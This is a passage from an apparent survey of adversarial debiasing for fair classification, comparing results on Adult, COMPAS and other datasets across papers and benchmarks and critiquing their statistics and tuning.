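The proofs don't show how well adversarial training works with ordinary networks and real data. The earliest evidence comes from the papers that proposed the methods, published between 2015 and 2020. On real data, the discriminator usually made predictions much fairer and lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Six of the seven papers discussed here used the Adult dataset, so some of their numbers can be compared.

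### Hiding the attribute in a representation

Edwards and Storkey tested their encoder on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, and on Diabetes, a set of about 100,000 US hospital records. The Diabetes task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital, and the protected attribute is whether the record lists the patient as Caucasian. They compared their method with learned fair representations (LFR), a non-adversarial method from 2013. LFR describes each person by their probabilities of belonging to different clusters, and chooses the clusters so that they reveal little about the protected attribute.

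Both methods have many settings, such as the number of layers and the weights on the loss terms. Edwards and Storkey drew 100 random settings for each method and trained a model with each one. They scored the models on validation data by

accuracy − t × group gap

where t is the number of points of accuracy that one point of the gap is worth. For each t between 0 and 3, they took the best model of each kind and compared the two on test data. They repeated all of this on five random splits of the data.

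The adversarial method had the higher average score at every t on both datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for most values of t on Adult and for values up to about 2 on Diabetes. These intervals are probably too narrow. Each Adult split puts 35,000 of the 45,222 rows in the training set, so two training sets share about 77% of their rows, and the five differences are not independent.

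The design also compares the best of 100 models with the best of 100 others, which gives little information about a typical run. Edwards and Storkey report that LFR often got stuck during training and needed many attempts to give good results. They add that adversarial models are also difficult to train because the interaction between the networks is unstable.

In the same experiments, as the discriminator term's share of the combined weight on prediction and fairness increased, the group gap on the Adult dataset fell roughly linearly and then levelled off. Zhao and Gordon later found a similar plateau at high fairness weights.

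Edwards and Storkey also trained a network to remove text from photographs of faces. They added text to half of the training photographs, and a discriminator estimated whether each output image contained any. The network was never given the same photograph with and without text, but it learned to fill in plausible faces, with flaws visible on zooming in. This experiment is closer to an ordinary GAN than the fairness experiments are, because the text-free photographs supply a fixed target.

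### How much data the discriminator needs

Companies often don't know their users' protected attributes, and collecting them is expensive. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) therefore gave the discriminator its own small sample of 500 to 4,000 people from the Adult dataset. The classifier had one hidden layer of 128 units, which also served as the discriminator's input. They trained the two together by gradient reversal. Without a discriminator, the classifier was 82.3% accurate and had a group gap of 19 points. All results are averages over ten runs.

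In most cases, data on just 500 people, about 1.5% of the training data, was enough to make the predictions noticeably fairer. The discriminator trained on each person's data about 6,400 times, in batches of 32 over 100,000 steps.

Samples with equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than samples with the dataset's own proportions (67% men), and their results varied much less between runs, but they also reduced accuracy more. This may be partly because an unbalanced sample leaves the discriminator less to learn. About 85% of the high earners in the data are men, so the entropy of sex among them is 0.61 bits instead of 1, and guessing "man" every time already works well.

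Beutel and colleagues also varied the labels in the sample. A sample of high earners did most to equalise true positive rates, and a sample of low earners did most to equalise true negative rates, as the theory predicts. A sample with equal numbers of high and low earners improved every measure.

The paper associates a sample containing both labels with demographic parity, but this depends on how the sample is balanced. Suppose it contains equal numbers of high-earning women, high-earning men, low-earning women and low-earning men. A perfect classifier's predictions would be independent of sex within this sample, but in the full population they would show a gap of about 20 points between men and women. A discriminator trained on the sample would not penalise the part of the gap that comes from unequal base rates.

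### Using the representation for new tasks

Madras and colleagues tested whether a representation stays fair when someone else trains the classifier. They trained an encoder against a discriminator, froze the encoder, and trained a new classifier on its output with no fairness term.

On Adult, Madras and colleagues compared discriminator losses designed for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. They took the median of seven runs at each fairness weight and kept only the weights with the best trade-offs, which leaves out any weights at which training went badly. When violations of a criterion were small, the loss designed for that criterion tended to give the highest accuracy. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere, and they attribute this to the instability of adversarial training.

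Their main result uses the Heritage Health dataset, which contains insurance claims and medical records for over 60,000 patients. The protected attribute was whether a patient was over or under 70. The original label was the Charlson index, an estimate of a patient's risk of dying in the next several years. New classifiers then used the frozen representation to predict, for each of ten conditions, whether a patient had filed a claim that year.

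The table gives the equalized-odds violation, which is the difference between the groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for the individual tasks.

| Classifier | Average violation | Tasks on which it was fairest |
|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on the data, no fairness term | 0.261 | 0 |
| On a representation trained without a fairness term | 0.244 | 1 |
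| On a representation trained with a fairness penalty | 0.232 | 1 |
| On a representation whose discriminator saw only the output and true label | 0.249 | 1 |
| On LAFTR's representation | 0.158 | 7 |

LAFTR's average fairness violation was about 40% lower than that of the classifier trained directly on the data. The paper's text gives the improvement as about 20%, which does not match its task-by-task results. LAFTR lost only slightly more accuracy than the other representations.

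The discriminator that saw only the output and the true label, as in Zhang and colleagues' method for equalized odds, hardly helped on the new tasks. This supports Madras and colleagues' argument for giving the discriminator the representation. LAFTR's representation still contained some information about age, since a separate network could predict the age group from it with 76.1% accuracy. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time, and predictions from the other representations were over 78% accurate.

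### A continuous attribute and a physics experiment

Louppe and colleagues applied the discriminator to the classifier's score. They began with an artificial problem that has a continuous Z and two equally likely classes of two-dimensional points. Points in class 0 are normally distributed around (0, 0), and points in class 1 around (1, 1 + Z). Z has a standard normal distribution and is not an input to the classifier, so class 1 moves up or down by an amount unknown to the classifier.

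An ordinary network gave clearly different score distributions for Z = −1, 0 and 1, because class 1 is easier to recognise when it lies further up. Training against a discriminator made the three distributions almost identical. It also bent the boundary between the classes towards the vertical, so the score depended mainly on the first coordinate.

That is a sensible solution, because the first coordinate has the same distribution whatever Z is. If a classifier used only this coordinate, its output would be exactly independent of Z and correct about 69% of the time. The most accurate classifier also uses the second coordinate, so its score depends on Z.

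The paper's loss curves show how training reached this compromise. Training started from the ordinary classifier, and at first the prediction loss L_Y rose as the classifier became less accurate. The discriminator's loss L_Z rose with it. Later L_Y fell again, though not to its minimum, while L_Z approached 1.419 nats, the entropy of a standard normal variable. The combined objective, L_Y − λL_Z, levelled off above H(Y|X) − λH(Z), the ideal value that no classifier can reach on this problem.

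Louppe and colleagues then tested the method in particle physics, which has an independent measure of whether giving up accuracy was worthwhile. The classifier had to distinguish jets of particles from a W boson from ordinary jets. Z indicated whether the recording also contained pileup, debris from an average of 50 other proton collisions. The discriminator trained only on ordinary jets, so it penalised differences between recordings with and without pileup in how often the classifier mistook ordinary jets for W jets.

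A separate measure, the approximate median significance, estimated how strong the evidence for a new particle would be after allowing for uncertainty about Z. Averaged over five runs, it peaked at about 7 without a discriminator and about 7.8 with λ = 10. The peak was lower with λ = 500 because the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of independence.

This is good evidence that a less accurate classifier can be more useful, but it does not show that adversarial training was the best way to get one. Louppe and colleagues expected earlier methods to give similar results for a yes-or-no Z like this one, though they knew of no other method for a continuous Z.

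### When the weight on the group turns negative

In Zhang and colleagues' artificial example, the group r is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity v is normally distributed around r with variance 1. The variables u and w are measurements of v, each with added noise of variance 1. The label is positive if w is above zero, and the classifier receives r and u.

Ordinary logistic regression learned approximately

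P(Y=1) = σ(0.7u + 0.7r)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Training against a discriminator for demographic parity changed this to

P(Y=1) = σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The weight on the group is now negative because of how the data are generated, although this may look like discrimination in the other direction. The measurement u equals r plus noise, so it is 1 unit higher on average in group 1. Subtracting r leaves only the noise, which has the same distribution in both groups.

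Here are the rates of positive predictions at a threshold of 0.5, calculated from the normal distributions in the example. The middle row is for a classifier that does not receive the group.

| Classifier | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, using u and r | 50% | 92% | 42 points |
| Ordinary, using u only | 61% | 84% | 23 points |
| Adversarial, using u and r | 76% | 76% | 0 |

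The true labels are positive for 50% of group 0 and 76% of group 1, a difference of 26 points. The ordinary classifier therefore exaggerates the real difference, and removing r reduces the gap only to 23 points. The classifier needs to know the group to remove the gap entirely while still using u. A lender who is not allowed to use a person's sex in decisions could not apply this solution.

The paper's next experiment uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The model completes analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to …". Zhang and colleagues computed a direction in the embedding space that corresponds to gender. The discriminator used the model's answer to estimate how far the correct answer lies along this direction. The model had only one parameter, a vector w, and it partly removed each answer's component in the direction of w.

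Adding the discriminator reduced the angle between w and the gender direction from nearly 90 degrees to about 55, so the model removed part of the gender component. For "he is to she as doctor is to …", the closest answers changed from "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" to "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". The paper gives only this example and does not report how accuracy changed across the whole set.

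### Who bears the errors on Adult

For equalized odds on Adult, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier once with a discriminator and once without. These are the results on the test set.

| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners, predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners, predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
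| Low earners, predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low earners, predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and both error rates became nearly equal across the groups. The gap between the groups' positive prediction rates fell from 17 points to 10. A gap remained because the groups' base rates differ by 19 points, which under equalized odds implies a gap of about 9 points.

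The classifier recognised only two more high-earning women (327 instead of 325), and the false negative rates for women and men converged because it missed 222 more high-earning men. Among low earners, false positives rose from 120 to 313 for women and fell from 697 to 533 for men.

After debiasing, the classifier made 249 more errors in total, 191 of them about women, who are only a third of the test set. Among women predicted to have high incomes, the share who actually had them fell from 73% to 51%, while for men it rose from 75% to 78%. Whether this harms women depends on how the prediction is used. If a positive prediction leads to a loan, more low-earning women receive one, including some who may be unable to repay it.

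Zhang and colleagues found that neither remaining difference was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives. But the test set has only 590 high-earning women. The 95% interval for the difference in false negative rates runs from about 3 points in women's favour to 5 points in men's, so a gap of several points remains possible. The significance test also accounts only for chance in who is in the test set. Another training run could give a different classifier, and Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy".

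The paper also lists error rates for Beutel and colleagues' method, where the difference in false positive rates grows from 7 to 15 points after debiasing. That comparison is hard to interpret because the two methods started from very different classifiers. Before debiasing, the false positive rate for women was 18.8% in Beutel and colleagues' model and 2.5% in Zhang and colleagues' model.

### Decision trees in the generator's place

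Neural networks are not always the best choice for tabular data such as the Adult dataset. In *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) used gradient-boosted decision trees as the classifier instead.

Gradient boosting builds up a score by adding one small tree at a time. Before each addition, it calculates in which direction, and how strongly, each person's score should move to reduce the loss. The next tree learns to predict these adjustments from the person's features. A decision tree has no smooth parameters for backpropagation to change, but boosting needs only the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, and a neural discriminator can supply that. Grari and colleagues therefore fit each tree to

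−∂L_Y/∂s + λ ∂L_Z/∂s

where s is the person's score. They then update the discriminator on the new scores and add another tree.

Earlier trees never change, so the classifier can correct their bias only by adding trees that counteract it. Grari and colleagues found that if the trees learn too quickly at the start, the discriminator has difficulty removing the bias later.

An invented car insurer illustrates the method. Claims depend on how aggressive and how inattentive a driver is, and neither quality depends on the driver's sex. The insurer sees only the driver's age, which is related to inattention, and the colour of the car, which is related to both aggressiveness and sex. The parity ratio, which is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, was 0.67 with ordinary boosting. Adversarial training raised the ratio by 29 points, mostly by ignoring the colour,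 but lowered accuracy by 10 points.

The two sexes have equal base rates in this example, so a perfect classifier would satisfy parity. Enforcing parity still reduces accuracy because a useful feature also reveals the protected attribute.

Grari and colleagues used four real datasets: Adult, COMPAS, Default (30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers) and Bank (45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank). They averaged the results over ten random splits and tuned every fair method to a parity ratio of about 0.90. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last row shows a non-adversarial method that limits the covariance between the protected attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary.

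| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Default | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no fairness term | 86.8 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 90.8 |
| Neural network, no fairness term | 85.3 | 67.5 | 82.1 | 90.3 |
| Boosted trees, neural discriminator | 84.9 | 64.5 | 82.2 | 90.2 |
| Boosted trees, logistic discriminator | 84.4 | 61.8 | 81.5 | 90.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 83.3 | 64.1 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| Fairness constraints | 82.2 | 63.9 | 80.7 | 89.2 |

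The fair trees were more accurate than Zhang and colleagues' method on all four datasets, but most of this advantage seems to come from using trees, not from better fairness training. On Adult, the fair trees were 1.9 points less accurate than ordinary trees, while Zhang and colleagues' method was 2.0 points less accurate than the ordinary neural network. On COMPAS, the fair trees lost 4.6 points and Zhang and colleagues' method lost 3.4.

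The neural discriminator did better than the logistic one every time, by 2.7 points on COMPAS. Its only input was the score, a single number. A logistic discriminator can detect that one group tends to have higher scores, but not, for example, that one group has more scores at both extremes. Grari and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the discriminator needs to divide the score into several ranges.

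On Adult, enforcing equalized odds reduced accuracy much less than enforcing parity, as expected from the theory. The fair trees reached 86.4% accuracy, 0.4 points below ordinary trees, while the differences in false positive and false negative rates fell from 0.06 and 0.07 to 0.02 each. On Bank, however, the difference in false negative rates was 0.06 for ordinary trees and 0.07 for the fair ones. Grari and colleagues suggest this happened because positive labels, at 11.7% of the data, were too rare.

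### Training on corrupted labels

Roh and colleagues tested whether fairness methods still work when someone has tampered with the training data. They used 2,000 artificial examples with two features, and the COMPAS and Adult datasets with sex as the protected attribute. They flipped 10% of the training labels, all within one group, choosing the flips that would reduce accuracy most, and left the test labels correct.

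The FR-Train paper compares its method, which has a fairness discriminator and a robustness discriminator, with Zhang and colleagues' method and two non-adversarial ones, fairness constraints and label bias correction. Label bias correction repeatedly changes the weights of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with clean labels and then with flipped ones.

| Method | Artificial data | COMPAS | Adult |
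|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no fairness term | 88.5 / 81.9 | 67.4 / 63.1 | 84.7 / 81.9 |
| Fairness constraints | 80.6 / 76.0 | 68.2 / 61.2 | 82.6 / 80.1 |
| Label bias correction | 76.0 / 71.5 | 67.1 / 67.1 | 82.5 / 79.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 81.1 / 76.9 | 68.0 / 57.0 | 76.7 / 56.3 |
| FR-Train | 80.7 / 81.4 | 67.6 / 67.0 | 82.4 / 80.9 |

The parity ratios of the four fair methods were between 0.74 and 0.87, compared with 0.19 to 0.47 for logistic regression. With clean labels, fairness constraints were about as accurate as FR-Train on the artificial data and slightly more accurate on COMPAS and Adult. With flipped labels, FR-Train's accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, while that of Zhang and colleagues' method fell by 11 points on COMPAS and 20 on Adult. Their method's resulting accuracy on Adult, 56.3%, is far below the 75% that a classifier would get by predicting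 a low income for everyone.

Cleaning the data first with a separate robust-training method was not a reliable alternative. It raised the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' method on the corrupted Adult data from 56.3% to 64.7%, but lowered the accuracy of fairness constraints on the artificial data from 76.0% to 52.9%.

A further test on COMPAS with flipped labels removed parts of FR-Train. Accuracy was 58.0% without the robustness discriminator, 62.4% with the discriminator but without using it to weight the training examples, and 67.0% with the full method. So the fixed target that FR-Train takes from GANs accounts for about half of the improvement, and the example weights for the rest.

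FR-Train was less successful at equalized odds on Adult. The ratio between the two groups' false positive rates rose only from 0.29 to 0.50, so one group's rate was still twice the other's.

Roh and colleagues also repeated FR-Train's experiments on corrupted data with ten random seeds. They report the mean plus or minus half a standard deviation, which makes the results look more stable than the usual format would. The table below gives full standard deviations (SD).

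| Dataset | Accuracy in the main comparison | Ten-seed mean | SD | Parity ratio, ten-seed mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 81.4% | 80.5% | 1.6 | 0.795 | 0.038 |
| COMPAS | 67.0% | 65.3% | 1.0 | 0.827 | 0.054 |
| Adult | 80.9% | 79.6% | 1.2 | 0.871 | 0.068 |

In all three cases the accuracy in the main comparison is higher than the ten-seed mean. On COMPAS, the mean is nearly 2 points below the 67.1% achieved by label bias correction, as Roh and colleagues acknowledge. On Adult, it is slightly below the 80.1% achieved by fairness constraints, although FR-Train's parity ratio is much better, 0.871 compared with 0.741. Roh and colleagues ran the ten-seed test only for their own method, so the paper doesn't show how much the other methods' results would vary.

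### Comparing results across the papers

Roh et al. and Grari et al. both tested Zhang et al.'s method and fairness constraints on clean Adult data, aiming for demographic parity. Their results agree for only one of the two methods.

| Method | Roh and colleagues: accuracy (parity ratio) | Grari and colleagues: accuracy (parity ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness constraints | 82.6% (0.83) | 82.2% (0.90) |
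| Zhang and colleagues' method | 76.7% (0.85) | 83.3% (0.90) |

The adversarial method is the worst of the fair methods in Roh and colleagues' comparison but better than fairness constraints in the other paper. The two groups prepared the data differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 6.6 points, since the two papers' results for fairness constraints are so close. Differences in tuning are a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues warn that training diverges quickly with the wrong settings, and researchers who propose a new method usually know its settings better than those of its competitors. The low accuracy in Roh and colleagues' comparison may therefore reflect the difficulty of tuning the method more than what it can achieve.

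Accuracy on Adult before any fairness training also differed between papers. It was 82.3% for Beutel and colleagues' network, 84.7% for Roh and colleagues' logistic regression, 86.0% for Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression and 86.8% for Grari and colleagues' trees. This 4.5-point range is larger than the loss of accuracy that most of the papers report from making the classifier fair on this dataset. Accuracy after debiasing is therefore a poor way to compare methods from different papers unless they started with the same classifier.

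Small differences within a paper can also be due to chance. If FR-Train's parity ratio has a standard deviation of 0.068 on the corrupted Adult data, two runs that differ only in random seed will typically be about 0.08 apart. The four fair methods in the same paper have ratios between 0.825 and 0.850 on clean Adult data, so single runs could not establish which of them is fairest.

Relying so heavily on Adult creates another problem, because the dataset has few high-earning women. In Zhang and colleagues' test set, misclassifying six more of them raises the female false negative rate by a percentage point. Later researchers who choose settings based on results from the same dataset may be fitting their methods to a few hundred people.

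## Benchmarks: how results vary over repeated runs

The first papers averaged at most ten runs per setting, and some results, such as Zhang and colleagues' error rates on Adult, came from a single run. So few runs are weak evidence for an adversarial method, because two runs with the same settings can produce very different classifiers. Later benchmarks used more runs and compared adversarial methods with other methods under the same conditions. Most are less favourable to adversarial training than the original papers.

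### How to measure instability

A random seed fixes a network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The simplest measure of instability is the standard deviation of a result, such as the group gap, over runs with different seeds. Many benchmarks also change the split between training and test data from run to run, so their standard deviations partly reflect chance differences in the data.

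A confidence interval from a single run does not cover variation between training runs, because the usual method, the bootstrap, resamples the test set but keeps the same trained model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six speech models that differ only in their seed. For Black speakers, the spread between the six models was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from one run. These models had no discriminator to make training less stable.

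Choosing the best run makes the problem worse. If results are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean. A very unstable method can therefore have an excellent best run even if it achieves nothing on average.

Another measure is whether the gap shrinks steadily as λ grows. It should, because users set λ to balance accuracy against fairness. If it doesn't, they can find a good setting largely by chance.

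Results can also change during a single run. In the earlier two-variable model with λ = 4, the gap was 1 point at step 10 and 7 points at step 13, although its equilibrium value was 4. Someone who stopped training at step 10 would report near-parity. Averaging the training curves of many runs can hide these swings, because swings that occur at different times cancel out in the mean and only widen the spread around it.

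### Penalising the gap directly

A classifier's score is a single number, so comparing it between two groups does not require a second network. The simplest alternative to a discriminator is a gap penalty, which changes the training loss to

L_Y + λ |average score in group 0 − average score in group 1|

Both averages come from the current batch. For equal opportunity, they include only people with a positive label.

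In the two-variable model, a discriminator with slope u gains uw − u²/2 from a gap of w. Its best slope is u = w, which gives w²/2, so a discriminator that always used this slope would act as a penalty on the squared gap. Computing the penalty directly removes the delay that lets the two networks oscillate.

Two groups can have the same average score and still be treated differently. Suppose everyone in group A has a score of 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.7. Both averages are 0.4, so the penalty is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, nobody in group A gets a positive prediction, while half of group B does. A discriminator could identify everyone's group from the score.

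The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a direct penalty that can detect this difference. It compares every pair of people in a batch and measures whether those with similar scores also tend to have similar protected attributes. The similarity of two scores s and s′ is usually

k(s,s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / 2σ²)

where σ, the kernel width, sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. Let two people's attributes have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. With two groups of equal size, HSIC then works out as

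⅛ × (average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B)

With this kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the score is independent of the group.

In the example above, HSIC is 0.044 with a kernel width of σ = 0.3. If everyone in A scored 0.25 and everyone in B scored 0.55, HSIC would be 0.098. With σ = 3, the two values are 0.000009 and 0.00125, so the difference in averages counts over 100 times as much as the difference in spread. A wide kernel therefore makes HSIC almost entirely a penalty on the gap between averages.

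### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments for *FFB*, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, using 14,428 GPU hours. Ten of their 14 main datasets are tabular, including Adult and COMPAS, and four contain labelled photographs of faces. They compared gap penalties, a penalty based on mutual information, HSIC, and two adversarial methods. One, which they call AdvDebias, gives the discriminator the classifier's prediction, and the other, LAFTR, gives it the internal representation. They used gradient reversal in both to improve stability.

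Ordinary classifiers were first trained ten times on each dataset, with different seeds and splits. On Adult, accuracy was 85.4 ± 0.3% (mean ± standard deviation), and the group gap between men and women was 16.7 ± 0.7 points. Some other datasets were poor tests of fairness. The gap between age groups on the Bank data varied widely between runs (10.9 ± 4.3 points), and the gap on a task about people moving house was close to zero (0.2 ± 0.2 points).

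To combine results across datasets, Han and colleagues divided each one by the ordinary classifier's result and plotted accuracy against fairness. HSIC had the best trade-off overall, though it did less well on images. AdvDebias's results were scattered, with no consistent trade-off. Increasing the fairness weight usually narrowed the gap for the other methods, but AdvDebias was hard to control this way.

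They tried 14 values of λ for AdvDebias, from 0.2 to 4. A narrow range probably doesn't explain the weak response, because the gap in Zhao and Gordon's results fell from 11 points to 3 as the weight rose from 1 to 5. But Zhao and Gordon's discriminator took a hidden layer as input, so the two sets of weights may not be exactly comparable.

The training procedure could explain part of the variation between runs. Gradient reversal updates both networks at once, and in the two-variable model, simultaneous updates require smaller steps than alternating ones. The benchmark therefore shows that one common implementation is unreliable at its default settings, but not that adversarial debiasing is unstable in general.

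The fairness curves varied more than the accuracy curves for every kind of method. Han and colleagues found that fairness stabilized if they kept training until the learning rate (the step size) was very small. But very small steps barely change a classifier, so a flat curve at the end does not show that training has reached an equilibrium. Runs with different seeds could still end with different fairness gaps.

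In the text experiment, the classifier had to label online comments from the Jigsaw dataset as toxic or not. Han and colleagues write that accuracy was less stable than fairness, the opposite of the pattern for tables and images. They contradict this in the caption of their training plot, where they describe fairness as less stable. Their trade-off plot for text includes only the gap penalty, HSIC and the mutual-information penalty, so it provides no evidence about adversarial methods.

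Changing the fairness weight reportedly did not affect the group gap on text but did affect the ratio of the groups' positive rates. The ratio can change while the gap stays the same. For example, rates of 40% and 48% have the same gap as rates of 60% and 68%, but the ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.88. The ordinary classifier's gap between genders was only 8.2 ± 3.4 points, so the effect of any method would be hard to see clearly.

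### Why LAFTR looked more stable

LAFTR uses a discriminator, yet it had the most stable fairness curves of all the methods tested, including the direct penalties. A discriminator therefore does not by itself make results erratic.

The comparison cannot show which part of LAFTR made the difference. LAFTR moves the discriminator to the representation, adds a decoder, and, in its original design, does not use cross-entropy for the discriminator. The benchmark also used different fairness weights for the two methods. An experiment would have to change one of these at a time to isolate the cause.

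Stable results can also mean that a method has little effect. If the discriminator's gradients vanish, which is more likely when its input is a representation than when it is a score, the classifier trains almost as it would without the discriminator, and its measured unfairness stays steady but high.

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, found some support for this when they reran the benchmark's code. LAFTR generally had poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness, except on COMPAS. They suggest that LAFTR struggles when preprocessing turns categories into many separate inputs, and that it did well on COMPAS because that dataset has the fewest inputs. But Han and colleagues list 405 inputs for COMPAS after preprocessing, compared with 101 for Adult and 58 for the German credit data, so this explanation does not fit.

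### Other training settings

Ganesh and colleagues reran the benchmark because Han and colleagues had used only one training configuration per dataset. The rerun used seven configurations that differed in batch size, learning rate and network size, with several seeds and fairness weights for each.

No method was consistently best on Adult, where race was the protected attribute. HSIC did best in the original configuration, but the gap penalty and the mutual-information penalty matched or beat it in others. With batches of 4,096 people and a learning rate of 0.1, ten times the default, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to converge. AdvDebias and LAFTR, which did not stand out in other configurations, achieved good fairness scores in this one. This is surprising because, according to the simple two-variable model, large steps should destabilise an adversarial game first.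 Real networks trained with Adam, which rescales every step, evidently behave differently.

HSIC was weaker on COMPAS and the German data, where the default batch has only 32 people. HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of people within a batch, and a batch of 32 has 496 pairs, compared with over 500,000 in a batch of 1,024.

Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the best runs of each method. Several methods had competitive trade-offs on almost every dataset, and on the German data all seven did. This comparison is useful for someone who can run a long search, but it leaves out the bad runs that make a method unreliable.

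They also measured ambiguity, the share of people whose predicted label changes between models of similar accuracy. The table gives it in per cent.

| Dataset | No fairness term | Gap penalty | HSIC | LAFTR | AdvDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17 | 30 | 28 | 32 | 47 |
| Bank | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 26 |
| German | 55 | 57 | 55 | 59 | 87 |
| COMPAS | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Public health insurance | 27 | 33 | 34 | 45 | 69 |

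AdvDebias had the highest ambiguity of the eight training methods on six of the ten tasks. On Adult, nearly half of the people would get a different prediction from at least one equally accurate model. Two classifiers can have the same group gap and still disagree about many individuals, so ambiguity measures instability that the spread of the gap does not. The figures depend on how many models are compared, since adding a model can raise ambiguity but not lower it.

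AdvDebias was among the fastest methods. A run on Adult took 1 minute 40 seconds, the same as ordinary training, while HSIC took 2 minutes. But users lose this speed advantage if they have to repeat the training to find a good run.

### Adversarial training and direct penalties on Adult

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, report one of the worst results for adversarial debiasing. Their rival method penalizes the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, another kernel-based measure of the difference between two groups' score distributions. Their results for Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, are below as means and standard deviations over ten runs, with gaps in percentage points.

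| Method | Accuracy (%) | Group gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Gap penalty | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| HSIC | 82.9 ± 0.2 | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 1.2 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

On average, adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy by 4 points and left the group gap unchanged. The gap also varied eight times as much from run to run as it did for an ordinary classifier, and the 95% confidence interval for the average gap is about 11 to 22 points. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the smallest gap in ten such runs would be about 5 points, which would look like a success if someone reported it alone.

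The gap penalty almost eliminated the group gap but more than doubled the difference in true positive rates, which can happen when base rates differ between groups.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Liu and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they searched fairness weights from 0.000001 to 150 for it but only from 0.5 to 3.5 for adversarial debiasing. Their training settings for Adult match the Fair Fairness Benchmark's defaults, so the result may reflect the same unreliable configuration and not be separate evidence. It is also far from what others achieved on this dataset. Grari and colleagues, who were also promoting a rival method, tuned Zhang and colleagues' method to a parity ratio of 0.90 with 83.3% accuracy.

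Liu and colleagues' results for their own penalty are also inconsistent. They report using a kernel width of 10 in their main experiments, but in a separate test of different widths, that value gave a group gap of 20.3 points, larger than the gap with no fairness term. With widths of 0.5 and 1, accuracy fell to 24.8%. That is the share of high earners in the data, so the classifier was apparently predicting a high income for nearly everyone. Direct penalties can therefore cause constant-prediction collapse too.

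### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Two other comparisons from 2025 are more favourable. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes a method that corrects an existing model's predictions, and reports that the method performs about as well as adversarial debiasing. With adversarial debiasing, the average parity ratio (where 1 is exact parity) was 1.003 on the German data, 1.034 on Adult and 1.000 on COMPAS. The 95% confidence intervals were narrow, at most ±0.023.

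Those intervals describe the average over repeated splits of the data, and they shrink as the number of splits grows. With 25 splits, for example, a 95% interval extends only about 0.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. The intervals therefore show that adversarial debiasing can reach parity on average, but a single run could be considerably further from it. The ordinary classifier for Adult also had an unusual parity ratio of zero, which means one group received no positive predictions.

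Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), who had no fairness method of their own to promote, compared seven fairness methods and an ordinary baseline in *Bias Begins with Data*. They assembled 44 datasets and formed 136 combinations of a dataset and one or more protected attributes. They trained each method and the baseline on every combination with five seeds and splits, for 5,440 models in total. Zhang and colleagues' method was among those that tended to rank well, but its rank varied considerably and it often reduced accuracy a lot to improve fairness. No method was consistently best. The comparison did not include HSIC or gap penalties, so it can't show whether a discriminator is better than a direct penalty.

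Simson and colleagues also tried to predict each method's effect on equalized odds from the properties of the dataset. For most methods, an important factor was how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. For adversarial debiasing, this mattered less than the mix of column types, such as the share of columns containing whole numbers or yes-or-no values. Its success might therefore depend more on whether training goes smoothly than on how difficult the fairness problem is, though a predictive association cannot establish this.

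A less favourable result comes from education software. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to the hidden features of four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They tried λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 1 on records from 19,822 Open University students. Fairness stayed essentially unchanged in every configuration that preserved accuracy, and they found no usable setting of λ.

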